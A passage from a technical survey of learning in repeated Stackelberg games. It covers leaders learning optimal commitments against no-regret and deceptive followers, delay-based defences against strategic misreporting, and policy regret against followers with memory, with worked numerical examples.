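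Hartline describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a loss earns -1 and a tie earns both players -6. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random and tie a third of the time. But if they take turns best responding to each other, they cycle through the six pairs that are not ties, and neither has any external or swap regret over the cycle. If a leader earned 1 whenever these two followers tied, it would average 1/3 per round in the Nash equilibrium but earn nothing from the cycle. Small incentives would not help the leader, because any replacement rule that changes a follower's play would lower that follower's payoff by at least 2.5 on average in the rounds it affects.

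### When the leader does not know the follower's payoffs

To secure V, the leader has to know the optimal commitment, which depends on the follower's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) show in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that a leader who doesn't know these payoffs cannot guarantee V against every no-regret follower. They show this with two games that differ only in what the follower earns when the leader plays Up.

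| Outcome | Leader | Follower in game 1 | Follower in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Down, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, the follower always prefers Right, so the leader should play Down, which earns 0.1. In game 2, the leader should mix evenly, which makes Left a best response, and the leader earns 0.5.

Suppose the follower always plays Right. A leader that does well in game 1 must then play Down in almost every round. In game 2, the leader sees the same responses, so it also plays Down and loses 0.4 per round. The follower has little regret because Right is the best response to Down in both games. If the leader departs from Down for too long, the follower switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, which keeps its regret low whatever the leader does. Until then, the follower can ignore the leader's experiments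 because only its regret at the end of the game counts.

A leader that knew which game it was playing could secure nearly V in either, so the only obstacle is learning which game it is. Requiring the follower to have low swap regret does not remove this obstacle, because this follower has only two actions and therefore has low swap regret as well. However, the construction relies on a follower whose algorithm is tailored to the leader's, a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

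### How long learning takes

The leader can do better if the follower has to keep its regret low throughout the game. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies games in which a leader could find a nearly optimal commitment with polynomially many queries to an exact best responder. The time the leader needs against a no-regret follower depends on which kind of regret the follower keeps low.

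| What the follower keeps low | Rounds the leader needs |
|---|---|
| External regret up to every point after an initial period | At most exponentially many |
| External regret over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds | Polynomially many |

They also construct a family of games in which polynomially many rounds are enough against any no-swap-regret follower, while some mean-based followers require exponentially many rounds in the number of leader actions. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in this form.

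The exponential growth comes from the follower's long memory. Against a follower that responds to the leader's average play, raising that average from 0.2 to 0.6 doubles the number of rounds played, and lowering it back to 0.2 triples that number. Each round trip therefore multiplies the number of rounds by six, so five round trips take a game from round 1,000 to about round 7.8 million.

A search for a single threshold avoids this because each step is half as long as the one before. In the Up/Down game, a leader that starts with 100 rounds of Down can find the threshold by about round 600. The difficulty arises when the leader has to test many commitments that are far apart. It is easier to learn how a follower with low swap regret responds, probably because it judges its current action only by the rounds in which it played that action, so many earlier rounds no longer affect its choice.

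### What knowledge restores learning

Zhang and colleagues show that the leader does not need to know the follower's payoffs exactly. Suppose it can estimate them, up to changes that leave every best response the same, with an error of order g(T)/T, and the follower's regret is at most of order f(T). The leader then chooses the best commitment at which the intended response is safely ahead of the alternatives. Under mild conditions on the game, its Stackelberg regret is at most of order

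√(T f(T)) + g(T).

The first term is the loss caused by the safety margin, which involves the same trade-off as in the previous section. The best margin is about √(f(T)/T). If f(T) = √T, the term is of order T^(3/4), which is worse than the √T rate for many exact best responders.

A leader that repeats one strategy cannot improve on this first term, even if it knows the payoffs. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the follower prefers Left when the leader plays Up and Right when the leader plays Down. The leader earns 3 from Down and Left, 1 from Down and Right, and nothing from Up. The Stackelberg value is 1.5, from an even mix of Up and Down. The follower plays Right until it has used up its regret allowance, then switches to Left. With 10,000 rounds and an allowance of 100, the leader's best choice is to play Down about 46% of the time, and it still loses about 2,350 in total relative to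 the Stackelberg value. The bound does not cover leaders that vary their strategy.

How the leader can obtain the estimate depends on what it knows about the follower's algorithm. Zhang and colleagues first consider two-action followers that always shift their mixed strategy towards the better response to the leader's latest move. Suppose the follower in the Up/Down game plays Right with probability 0.90, the leader plays p = 0.75, and the probability of Right then falls to 0.88. The leader now knows that Left is the best response to 0.75, although the follower still plays Right most of the time. Each test takes two rounds, so a binary search takes few rounds overall.

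If the leader also knows the follower's exact update rule, it can calculate the size of the payoff difference. Under exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.01, one round of Up raises the log-odds of Left over Right by 0.01 times the difference in their payoffs. In the Up/Down game that difference is 1, so a follower that was playing Left 50% of the time moves to 50.25%. Without noise, the leader needs to play each of its actions only once to recover every payoff difference that affects the follower's choices.

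With noisy updates, the leader has to repeat each action (T/g(T))² times, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Setting g(T) = T^(2/3) minimizes the total loss from learning, which is then of order T^(2/3). If the follower's regret is of order √T, this is less than the T^(3/4) loss from the safety margin.

This result is consistent with the exponential lower bound, even though exponential weights is mean-based. The bound holds for some mean-based algorithms, and the leader here sees the follower's exact probabilities and knows its learning rate. It can therefore infer the payoffs from small changes in those probabilities, long before the follower changes its preferred action.

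### Settling for a local optimum

A leader that knows only that the follower is mean-based can search locally. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call a commitment a local Stackelberg strategy if no commitment within distance δ of it improves the leader's payoff by more than εδ. Their leader moves its average strategy towards the best point of the current response region. When the follower's response changes, the leader finds the border and continues within the region. Near a local optimum, it looks for neighbouring regions with higher payoffs.

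Some of these neighbours may be too small to find by random trials in all directions. So after finding a border, the leader searches only along it, which removes one dimension from the search. This makes it much easier to hit a small region that touches several known borders.

The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game but contains a factor of about exp(1/(εδ)). In round t, the leader can move its average by only about 1/t, so its payoff rises by about εδ/t. These gains add up to about εδ ln T, so T must be exponential in 1/(εδ) for them to cover the whole range of payoffs. The factor is about 22,000 when εδ = 0.1 and about 485 million when εδ = 0.05. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that exponential growth in 1/ε is unavoidable, using games in which the leader must pass through a long chain of small regions to reach the optimum.

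A local optimum can give the leader much less than the Stackelberg value. In the Up/Down game, always playing Up (p = 1) is a local optimum because the follower keeps playing Left after any small reduction in p, which lowers the leader's payoff. A leader that starts near p = 1 can therefore settle at a payoff of 2 and never find the 3.5 available at p = 1/2. In security games, local and global optima give the leader the same payoff, so finding a local optimum is enough.

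### Predictions that may be wrong

Handina and colleagues give the leader a machine-learning model that either predicts the follower's payoffs or simulates its algorithm. They judge the model by how much the leader would lose if it committed as if the model were correct. If this loss is at most δ, and the simulator's own regret becomes low quickly enough, the leader can get within δ + ε of V in a polynomial number of interactions with the simulator and the follower. The simulator helps because it accepts any history as input, so the leader can start each query from an empty history, whereas the real follower remembers everything.

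If the leader does not know whether the advice is good, it has to check. One of their examples uses this game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 1, −5 | −10, −1 |

The follower plays Left when the probability of Up is at least 2/3, and the leader earns 1/3 at that threshold. The advice puts the threshold at 0.7. To check it, the leader tries 0.65 and 0.75. The follower plays Right at 0.65 and Left at 0.75, so the true threshold lies between them and the prediction is off by at most 0.05. Committing to 0.75 earns the leader 0.25, while committing to just below 2/3 would lose more than 3.

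In games with two actions per player, this kind of test lets the leader earn nearly V when the advice is accurate and keep its external regret low when it is not. The result assumes that the follower keeps its own regret low over every long stretch of rounds. Handina and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make both guarantees in all larger games against every no-regret follower. Some followers can steer a leader with low external regret away from the actions it would need to earn V.

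Checking that a recommended commitment is nearly optimal can also take about as long as finding one from scratch. If the follower's regret is low only over stretches of at least φ rounds, the check can take on the order of φmn rounds, where m and n are the numbers of leader and follower actions. With φ = 1,000 and ten actions each, φmn is 100,000 rounds.

Handina and colleagues therefore propose a weaker guarantee. The leader tries the advice, monitors the results and returns to a no-regret algorithm if they are poor. The leader then gets at least its payoff in some approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, the kind of outcome that arises when both players have low external regret. For some followers and some advice, it does strictly better. In a simulation with park rangers and elephant poachers, the method benefited from correct payoff predictions and returned to the no-regret algorithm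 when they were wrong.

This fallback can be poor. In the Up/Down game, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is Up and Left, so the fallback guarantees the leader about 2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 3.5.

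## Followers who mislead the leader for later gain

A myopic follower reveals its preferences with every response, and the leader uses that information to choose a better commitment for itself. A follower that cares about later rounds and knows the leader is learning may accept a worse payoff now to change what the leader concludes.

In the Up/Down game, the leader settles on p = 1/2 against an honest follower, which earns the leader 3.5 and the follower 0.5. Suppose the follower instead plays Right only when the leader plays pure Down, and Left otherwise. The leader then earns 3 from Down and at most 2 from any other commitment, so it settles on Down, and the follower earns 1 instead of 0.5.

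The follower gives up very little payoff by lying if the leader uses binary search. Honest and deceptive followers both play Right at p = 0 and Left at p = 1, and the search then goes as follows.

| Midpoint query | p tried, honest follower | Honest follower earns | p tried, deceptive follower | Deceptive follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
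| 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| After the search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With 14 midpoint queries, the deceptive follower earns 0.5 less in each of 13 rounds, a total loss of 6.5. In a game of 10,000 rounds, it then earns 0.5 more in each of the remaining 9,984, a total gain of 4,992. A less patient follower might not lie. If it values each round at g times the one before, lying benefits it only when g¹³ exceeds 1/2, which requires g to be above about 0.95.

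The leader loses about 5,000 and cannot detect this, because an honest follower with a threshold at 0 would have responded the same way. The leader's Stackelberg regret is low when measured against the responses it saw, so the benchmark for a deceptive follower has to use the follower's true best responses.

### Imitating another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies followers who consistently act as if they were a different type. In the paper's example, a defender can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher attacks one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on black-market prices.

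| Patrol | Attack | Defender | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against an honest type A, the defender should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then earns 0 in either area and attacks area 1, and the defender earns 0.5. Against type B, the defender should split its time evenly, which earns it 0. A type A poacher who acts like type B therefore faces the even split and earns 1 from attacking area 1. The defender then earns 0 against both types.

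The defender can prevent this by making the imitation unattractive. When the poacher appears to be type B, the defender patrols area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type B attacks area 2. This lowers the defender's payoff by only about 0.005. A type A poacher imitating type B must then attack area 2 as well, which earns −1/3 (the paper gives −1), less than it would get by behaving honestly. The defender's payoff averages 0.2475 over the two types, compared with 0 from the best single patrol strategy for both.

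In general, the leader commits to a menu with one strategy for each type that the follower might appear to be. The best menu is hard to compute, whereas without deception the leader could compute the best commitment against each type separately. With K types and leader payoffs between 0 and 1, the leader can secure 1/K of the best menu's payoff by optimising for a single type. Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much larger share unless P = NP, even if the follower has only three actions. The problem becomes tractable if the number of types is fixed, or if the leader may randomise over the menu's entries and must make honesty optimal for every type.

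Deception can also help both players. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so both players get −2. If the follower can convince the leader that it values mutual cooperation at 1, a leader restricted to pure actions will cooperate, and both get −1. A leader that can randomise would cooperate only half the time. Against such a leader, the follower should claim a value of 0, which makes cooperation appear to be its best response only if the leader always cooperates.

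### Finding the best lie

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower pretend to have any payoffs at all. They show that a follower that knows the leader's payoffs can induce the leader to settle on commitment x, with response j, exactly when u(x, j) is at least

M = max over x of min over k of u(x, k).

M is the leader's maximin value, the most it can secure whatever the follower does. The follower cannot induce an outcome worth less than M to the leader, because the leader would do better with its maximin strategy. To induce any other outcome, the follower can threaten to answer every commitment except the one it wants with the action that hurts the leader most.

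The threats must also be consistent with some table of payoffs, or the leader might notice the deception. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always construct such a table in polynomial time. The follower can also find the best lie easily by solving a linear program for each of its actions j, maximising its true payoff v(x, j) subject to u(x, j) ≥ M. Its task is therefore much easier than that of a leader trying to design a menu that resists deception.

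In the Up/Down game, M is 2, which the leader can secure by always playing Up. The follower can induce the outcome Down and Right because it gives the leader 3, which is more than M. The follower gets 1 from that outcome, and no lie can earn it more. The construction of Birmpas and colleagues leads to payoffs like these.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | −2 | −3 |
| **Down** | −1 | −1 |

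The fake payoffs for Left are the leader's payoffs with the sign reversed, as if the follower wanted only to hurt the leader. Right is as good as Left against pure Down and worse against every other leader strategy.

This lie works only if the leader expects the follower to break the tie at Down in the leader's favor. The follower can avoid relying on this by pretending that its payoff from Down and Right is −0.99. It then appears to prefer Right up to about p = 0.01, so the leader commits to that value and the follower earns 0.99. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always make the leader's optimal commitment unique in this way, with an arbitrarily small loss of payoff.

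### Deceiving a bandit algorithm

A follower can mislead a leader even if the leader never tries to estimate the follower's payoffs. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) considers a leader that runs a version of EXP3 or UCB on its own rewards. The leader commits to pure actions, which the follower observes. The paper illustrates the problem with this game.

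| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| **Bottom** | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always plays Left, so the leader learns to play Top and the follower earns 0.1. If the follower instead responds to Top with Right, the leader's rewards average 0.1 from Top and 0.2 from Bottom. The leader then learns to play Bottom, and the follower earns 1. The follower earns 0.05 less by playing Right instead of Left each time the leader tries Top, but the leader does this less and less often.

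To find the best lie, the follower goes through the pairs of actions from its highest payoff to its lowest. For each pair, it checks whether the leader would choose the leader's action in that pair if the follower answered every other leader action in the way that is worst for the leader. The first pair to pass is the best one the follower can induce.

Yu and Chen also give a version for a follower that has to learn both players' payoffs from noisy rewards. They prove that the probability that the leader ends the game on any other action tends to zero as the game gets longer, provided the leader uses their version of EXP3 or UCB. In a simulated game with five actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1, deception raised the follower's average reward by about 0.22 when the follower knew the payoffs and by about 0.3 when it had to learn them.

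They argue that a follower that sees only its own rewards can do no better than best respond, because it does not know which responses would hurt the leader. This may be too strong, since a patient follower could try different responses and watch how the leader's choices change.

### Waiting before using feedback

The follower lies because the leader soon acts on what it sees. Haghtalab and colleagues, who study non-myopic followers, therefore make the leader wait before acting. They assume that the follower knows the leader's algorithm and discounts future payoffs by a factor g per round, so a payoff s rounds from now is worth g^s times the same payoff now. One can interpret g as the probability that the follower stays in the game after each round.

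Suppose the leader uses each response only after D rounds. A lie today then cannot affect the leader's commitments until D rounds from now. If the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the most it can gain from the lie is

g^D + g^(D+1) + … = g^D/(1 − g).

A rational follower will not give up more in the current round than it can gain later, so the payoff from each response is within g^D/(1 − g) of the best available. For g = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the leader needs 0.9^D ≤ 0.001, so the delay D must be at least 66 rounds.

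| Discount factor g | Delay for a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 rounds |
| 0.99 | 917 rounds |
| 0.999 | 11,508 rounds |

In the Up/Down game, the follower's two actions differ in value by |1 − 2p|. With a tolerance of 0.01, the follower can lie only when p is between 0.495 and 0.505. If the leader finds the apparent threshold and commits 0.01 below it, the leader loses at most about 0.015 per round, compared with 0.5 under the original lie.

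### Learning from slightly dishonest responses

A leader that waits needs an algorithm that tolerates small lies and makes good use of the waiting rounds.

Ordinary binary search cannot recover from a lie near the threshold, so Haghtalab and colleagues give a more cautious search for a seller facing a buyer with a fixed valuation. After trying the midpoint of an interval of length w, the seller keeps an extra w/4 on the far side. The buyer can then misrepresent its valuation by up to w/4 without causing an error. However, each trial shrinks the interval to three-quarters of its length instead of half, so narrowing it to 1/10,000 of its original length takes about 33 trials instead of 14. Early trials tolerate larger lies because the interval is wider, so they need shorter delays.

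Between trials, the seller posts a price it already knows to be safe. As the interval shrinks, this price gets closer to the buyer's valuation, so the seller loses less revenue in each round it waits. Let H = 1/(1 − g), which is roughly the number of rounds the buyer looks ahead. The seller's total regret is then at most of order log T + H log H.

A cruder method works for any algorithm. The leader runs D copies of the algorithm in rotation, so each copy acts once every D rounds and gets its feedback before it acts again. But every copy has to learn from scratch, which can multiply regret by D.

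It is often easier to design an algorithm that works in batches, updating only after every B rounds. Batching does not guarantee a delay, because the last response in one batch can affect the first commitment in the next. The leader can fix this by running two copies of the algorithm on alternate batches. While one copy plays, the other waits, so at least B rounds pass before any response has an effect. This at most doubles the regret bound. Conversely, an algorithm with a delay of D satisfies the requirements for batches of D rounds, so delay and batching are equivalent up to a factor of two.

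How much a small lie hurts the leader depends on the application. In pricing with random valuations and in classification, a near-best response changes the leader's average payoff only slightly. In security games and general finite games, a near-best response matches the best response except near the borders between response regions, where the leader's payoff can jump. Haghtalab and colleagues prove the following bounds, up to constants and some logarithmic factors, for a leader that knows g.

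| Application | Regret at most |
|---|---|
| Security games with n targets | n(log T + H) |
| Pricing, fixed valuation | log T + H |
| Pricing, random valuations | √T + H |
| Classification of people who alter their data, d features | H^(1/4) √d T^(3/4) |
| Finite games with m + 1 leader actions | H√m/V + H²m³ |

In pricing with random valuations, the √T term is the same as against a myopic buyer, and the buyer's patience adds only H. The bound for finite games is much weaker. It depends on V, the volume of a ball that fits inside the response region containing the optimum. For a radius of 0.1 and m = 10, V is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound exceeds 12 billion.

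If the leader does not know g, it can run several copies of the search with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each copy keeps a set of commitments that might be optimal. Copies with long enough delays never remove the true optimum from their sets, so the leader plays a commitment that is still in the sets of as many of the slower copies as possible. In security games, this multiplies the regret bound by about log T.

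### Fewer trials in security games

Haghtalab and colleagues were looking for a security-game algorithm that tolerates small lies, and they found a faster search that also improves on earlier methods against honest attackers. Those methods treated each target as a separate optimisation problem, and the best of them needed on the order of n³ trial commitments. But the problems share a solution. Among commitments that put no coverage on targets the attacker would not choose, exactly one is optimal for the defender, and it also leaves the attacker with the lowest payoff.

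Every attack therefore provides useful information. If the attacker strikes target y when the trial commitment covers y with probability c, the optimal commitment must cover y with probability at least c. Otherwise, the attacker could earn more against the optimal commitment than against the trial one.

When the defender has one guard, a simple version of the search keeps a lower bound on each target's coverage and spreads the unassigned probability evenly. Suppose there are two targets, worth 2 and 1 to the attacker, who earns a target's value if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise.

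| Coverage tried | Target attacked | Lower bounds afterwards | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 2 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.625, 0.375 | 1 | 0.625, 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.6875, 0.3125 | 2 | 0.625, 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

The bounds approach the optimum of 2/3 and 1/3. With n targets, each trial assigns 1/n of what is left, so 60 trials with ten targets leave less than 0.2% unassigned. If the attacker may lie slightly, the defender sets each new bound a little lower. At the end, the defender also removes a little coverage from the target it would most like the attacker to choose, so that the attacker strictly prefers that target.

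The general version works for any number of guards. Each trial uses the centre of the set of commitments that might still be optimal, and the response rules out a substantial part of that set. The method gets within δ of the optimal coverage in order n log(n/δ) trials, treating the game's payoff parameters as constants. This is close to the best possible, because each response identifies only one of n targets and so gives little information. For an exact solution, the improvement is smaller, from order n³L to order n²L, where L is the number of bits in a payoff.

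### Followers that do not discount

Delay works only because the follower prefers payoffs now to payoffs later. At g = 0.999, the delay needed for a tolerance of 0.01 is longer than a game of 10,000 rounds. A follower that does not discount can keep lying in the Up/Down game for as long as necessary, because later gains of 0.5 per round eventually add up to more than any fixed loss. Haghtalab and colleagues (*Operations Research*, 2026) note that earlier results imply a regret of at least order H in pricing, even when buyers discount.

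In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) study what an uninformed player can achieve when neither player discounts and both choose their algorithms strategically. The players move simultaneously in each round of a game that is drawn at random from a known distribution and then stays fixed. One player knows which game was drawn, while the other receives at most an imperfect signal about it. They look for pairs of algorithms that form a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching algorithms.

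The informed player can always reach its Stackelberg value in some equilibrium by repeating its optimal commitment, slightly adjusted if necessary to avoid ties, against an opponent with low swap regret. But for some distributions of games, the other player cannot reach its own average Stackelberg value in any pure equilibrium, even if its signal is almost always right.

The proof uses two equally likely games that differ only in the informed player's payoffs. The informed player picks A or B, and the uninformed player picks C or D. The uninformed player's Stackelberg outcome is (A, C) in game 1 and (B, D) in game 2, but the informed player prefers (A, C) in both. If the uninformed player's algorithm led to its Stackelberg outcome in each game, the informed player would do better in game 2 by acting as if it were in game 1, so the two players' algorithms would not be in equilibrium.

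In some equilibria, the uninformed player learns which game it is playing but cannot use the knowledge to reach its Stackelberg value. If it tried, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that hides the information. An uninformed player that learned the game from an outside source could reach its Stackelberg value, because the informed player could not interfere with what it learned.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues explain that this result is consistent with the many algorithms that let an uninformed leader earn nearly V, because those algorithms face followers who do not play optimally over the whole game. For example, the honest follower that binary search faces in the Up/Down game would gain by lying.

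Better initial information is not always an advantage when neither player is fully informed. In one of the paper's examples, the player with the worse signal can identify the game from its own payoff after one round, while the other player learns nothing from its payoffs because they are the same in both games.

### A limited budget for manipulation

A follower that can deceive the leader only to a limited extent falls between a myopic follower and one that can lie indefinitely. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, November 2026) determines how the leader's regret depends on that limit. The follower has a private type, a single number, and chooses a numerical action in each round. The leader observes the action with noise, estimates the type, and uses the estimate in an incentive rule it announced in advance. The leader does best when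 its estimate is correct, but the follower would prefer the leader to have a different estimate.

The follower can shift its action away from its myopic best response by an amount m, which costs it a multiple of m². A budget C limits the expected total of these costs over the game. Güçlü and colleagues show that, in the worst case over types, the best achievable regret is of order

max{log T, min{C, T}}.

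With no manipulation, noise alone causes regret of order log T. Once the follower's deception budget C exceeds log T, regret grows in proportion to C, and it becomes linear in T if the budget allows a fixed amount of deception per round. This is because shifting every action by m uses a budget proportional to Tm² and moves the leader's average observation by m. The leader's loss in each round grows with the square of its estimation error, so its total loss is also proportional to Tm².

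The proof that no learning rule can do better shows that if the leader could tell two similar follower types apart too accurately, one of them would gain by copying the other within its budget. The leader can achieve the optimal rate without knowing the budget by averaging its past observations, after correcting for the effect of its own estimates. Both bounds hold even if the follower's manipulation falls somewhat short of optimal. They apply to one family of quadratic games, in which the leader can improve its estimates but cannot change the form of its incentive rule.

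Manipulation can even help a leader that uses a poor learning rule. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader relies only on the latest observation and fails to correct a bias. Without manipulation, the leader's estimate averages 0.46 times the true type. The follower wants the estimate to be three times the true type, so manipulation pushes it up, which is the right direction.

| Manipulation budget per round | Leader's average regret per round |
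|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1461 |
| 0.0003 | 0.1457 |
| 0.01 | 0.1546 |

The benefit is greatest at a budget of about 0.0003, where regret falls by only 0.3%. Beyond about 0.0012, the direct loss from the distorted actions outweighs the benefit of the better estimate. The leader would gain far more by correcting the bias.

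## Followers who remember past rounds

The deceptive followers of the previous section planned for future rounds, but followers may also respond to past ones. A customer who overpaid last month may stay away this month, whatever today's price. One choice by the leader then affects its payoff in many later rounds, and Stackelberg regret no longer measures how much payoff the leader lost by making that choice.

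Suppose the follower in the Up/Down game sees each commitment one round late, so it plays a best response to the previous one. If the leader commits to p = 1/2 in every round, the follower plays Right and the leader earns 3.5 per round. Stackelberg regret compares this with what another commitment would have earned in each round after the same history. Switching to Up in any one round would have earned 4 in that round, because the follower would not have reacted until the next. The leader therefore has a Stackelberg regret of 0.5 per round, although no commitment would have earned more if played in every round.

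### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that also replaces the history. Let bₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the follower's action in round t after the commitments x₁ to xₜ. Policy regret is

R_policy(T) = max over x of Σₜ u(x, bₜ(x, …, x)) − Σₜ u(xₜ, bₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)).

The first sum is what the leader would have earned by committing to x from the start, against a follower that had never seen anything else. If the follower has no memory, policy regret equals Stackelberg regret. With the one-round delay, Stackelberg regret is as misleading as external regret was without the delay. For example, always playing Up has no Stackelberg regret but a policy regret of 1.5 per round, while always playing p = 1/2 has no policy regret.

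A leader can lower its Stackelberg regret by provoking the follower. Suppose one action makes the follower refuse all trade in the next round. A leader that keeps repeating this action earns nothing. Its Stackelberg regret still stays close to zero, because no other action would have earned anything after the same history.

### Unlimited memory

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against a follower with unlimited memory. If the leader has k actions, its algorithm must open with some action with probability at least 1/k. Suppose the follower responds so that the leader earns 0 in every later round after that opening, and 1 per round after any other. The leader cannot undo its opening move, even if it later works out what went wrong, so over T rounds it loses at least about T/k on average compared with opening differently.

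The follower can also target a particular algorithm. If the leader uses EXP3, the follower can reproduce its calculations and impose a loss on each of the k actions equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. This pushes the probabilities towards equality, so the leader loses about 1/k per round. If the leader had instead played the same action every round, the probability the follower calculated for that action would have fallen, and the leader's average loss would have tended to zero.

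### Playing in blocks

Learning becomes possible if the follower's response depends only on the leader's current action and previous m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks of τ rounds. The leader repeats one action throughout each block, then gives the block's average payoff to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which treats the block as one round. After the first m rounds of a block, all the actions the follower remembers are the same, so the remaining payoffs are those the leader would have earned by always playing that action.

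If the bandit algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term covers the rounds in which the follower still remembers the previous block, and the last term covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the middle term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When R grows like √J, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

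With ten actions and a million rounds, the standard regret bound for EXP3 is about 12,700 against a follower without memory. If the follower remembers two earlier rounds, the leader uses blocks of about 18 rounds and the bound rises to about 163,000. The leader can choose this block length without knowing m, the number of earlier rounds the follower remembers. A leader that knows m can discard the first m payoffs of each block and adjust the block length. In one application, this reduces the bound's dependence on memory from a factor of m + 1 to about m^(1/3).

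The slower rate is unavoidable for a leader that sees only its own payoffs. Dekel and others proved a matching lower bound in 2014, as Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) recount in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. The bound applies even if the follower remembers only one round and that memory's only effect is to lower the leader's payoff when the leader changes its action.

### When low external regret and low policy regret conflict

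The 2018 paper also gives an example in which a leader cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low. The payoff depends on the leader's current action and its previous two:

- If all three are the same, the leader earns 1/2.
- If the previous two are the same and the current one differs, it earns 1.
- If the previous two differ, it earns 0 whatever it does now.

External regret here holds the leader's previous actions fixed. With two actions, A and B, some simple patterns give the following averages.

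| Pattern | Leader earns | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, … | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, A, B, B, … | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0 |

A leader that always plays A earns as much as it could with any fixed action, but in every round B would have earned twice as much. Alternating between A and B removes this regret, but only because every action then earns nothing.

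Arora and colleagues state that the conflict affects every sequence of play, but the pattern in the last row is an exception. Raising the payoff of 1/2 to 0.6 removes the exception. The leader then loses at least 0.2 each time it changes its action, because it earns 1 and then 0 when it could have earned 0.6 twice. A leader with vanishing average policy regret can therefore change its action in only a vanishing share of rounds. In nearly all the others, the action it isn't playing would have earned 1 instead of 0.6, so one of the two fixed actions would have earned at least about 0.2 more per round than the leader did.

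The paper argues that self-interested opponents are unlikely to behave like this. If the opponent runs a stable no-regret algorithm, low external regret also implies low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the leader's last m actions barely changes the opponent's play. Exponential weights, which stores only running totals, is one example.

But this version of policy regret changes only those last m actions, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Against exponential weights in the Up/Down game, a leader that always plays Up earns 2. Changing a few recent actions would leave the follower on Left, so the leader has no regret by this measure. If the leader had kept p just below 1/2 from the beginning, it would have earned almost 3.5.

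### Followers who respond to an average of past commitments

A voter may doubt a politician's latest promise and judge it by earlier ones. Hebbar and Langbort model such followers in *Responding to Promises*. In round t, the follower responds to a weighted average of the leader's commitments so far, including the current one. The average may weight the last B rounds equally, or the weights may shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time. If the leader never changes its commitment, the average equals that commitment, so the benchmark is the best fixed commitment against followers without memory.

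An adversary fixes the order of the follower types in advance. The leader knows the payoffs of all K types, but learns which type it faced only after each round. If followers don't remember past rounds, the leader can add imaginary followers to its record, as in *Learning in Auctions*. Its regret over T rounds is then at most of order √(KT), whether the followers play exact or quantal responses.

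When followers remember past rounds, the leader also has to change its commitment slowly, so that the average stays close to the current one. At the start, it draws a large random bonus for each of its actions. In every round, it plays the commitment that would have earned the most against all past follower types, bonuses included. One new observation rarely changes that commitment by much.

Followers must respond smoothly because moving slowly helps the leader only if a small lag has a small effect. Suppose the leader of the Up/Down game raises p by 0.01 per round and the follower averages the last ten commitments. The average then lags the current p by 0.045. Under quantal response with α = 7.6, this lag changes the chance of Right by at most about 17 percentage points, whereas an exact best responder could switch completely.

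For followers who average the last B commitments, *Responding to Promises* proves regret of order √(BT). This is better than T^(2/3) when B is fixed, because a leader that knows the payoffs and sees the type can calculate what untried commitments would have earned. If the weight on each past commitment is multiplied by γ each round, regret is of order √(T/(1 − γ)). If followers weigh the entire history equally, the bound grows in proportion to T and so guarantees nothing. The bound also grows with α, so it does not extend to exact best responders. Each round, the leader must solve an optimisation problem for which no polynomial-time method is known.

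### Why a short window can hide a long memory

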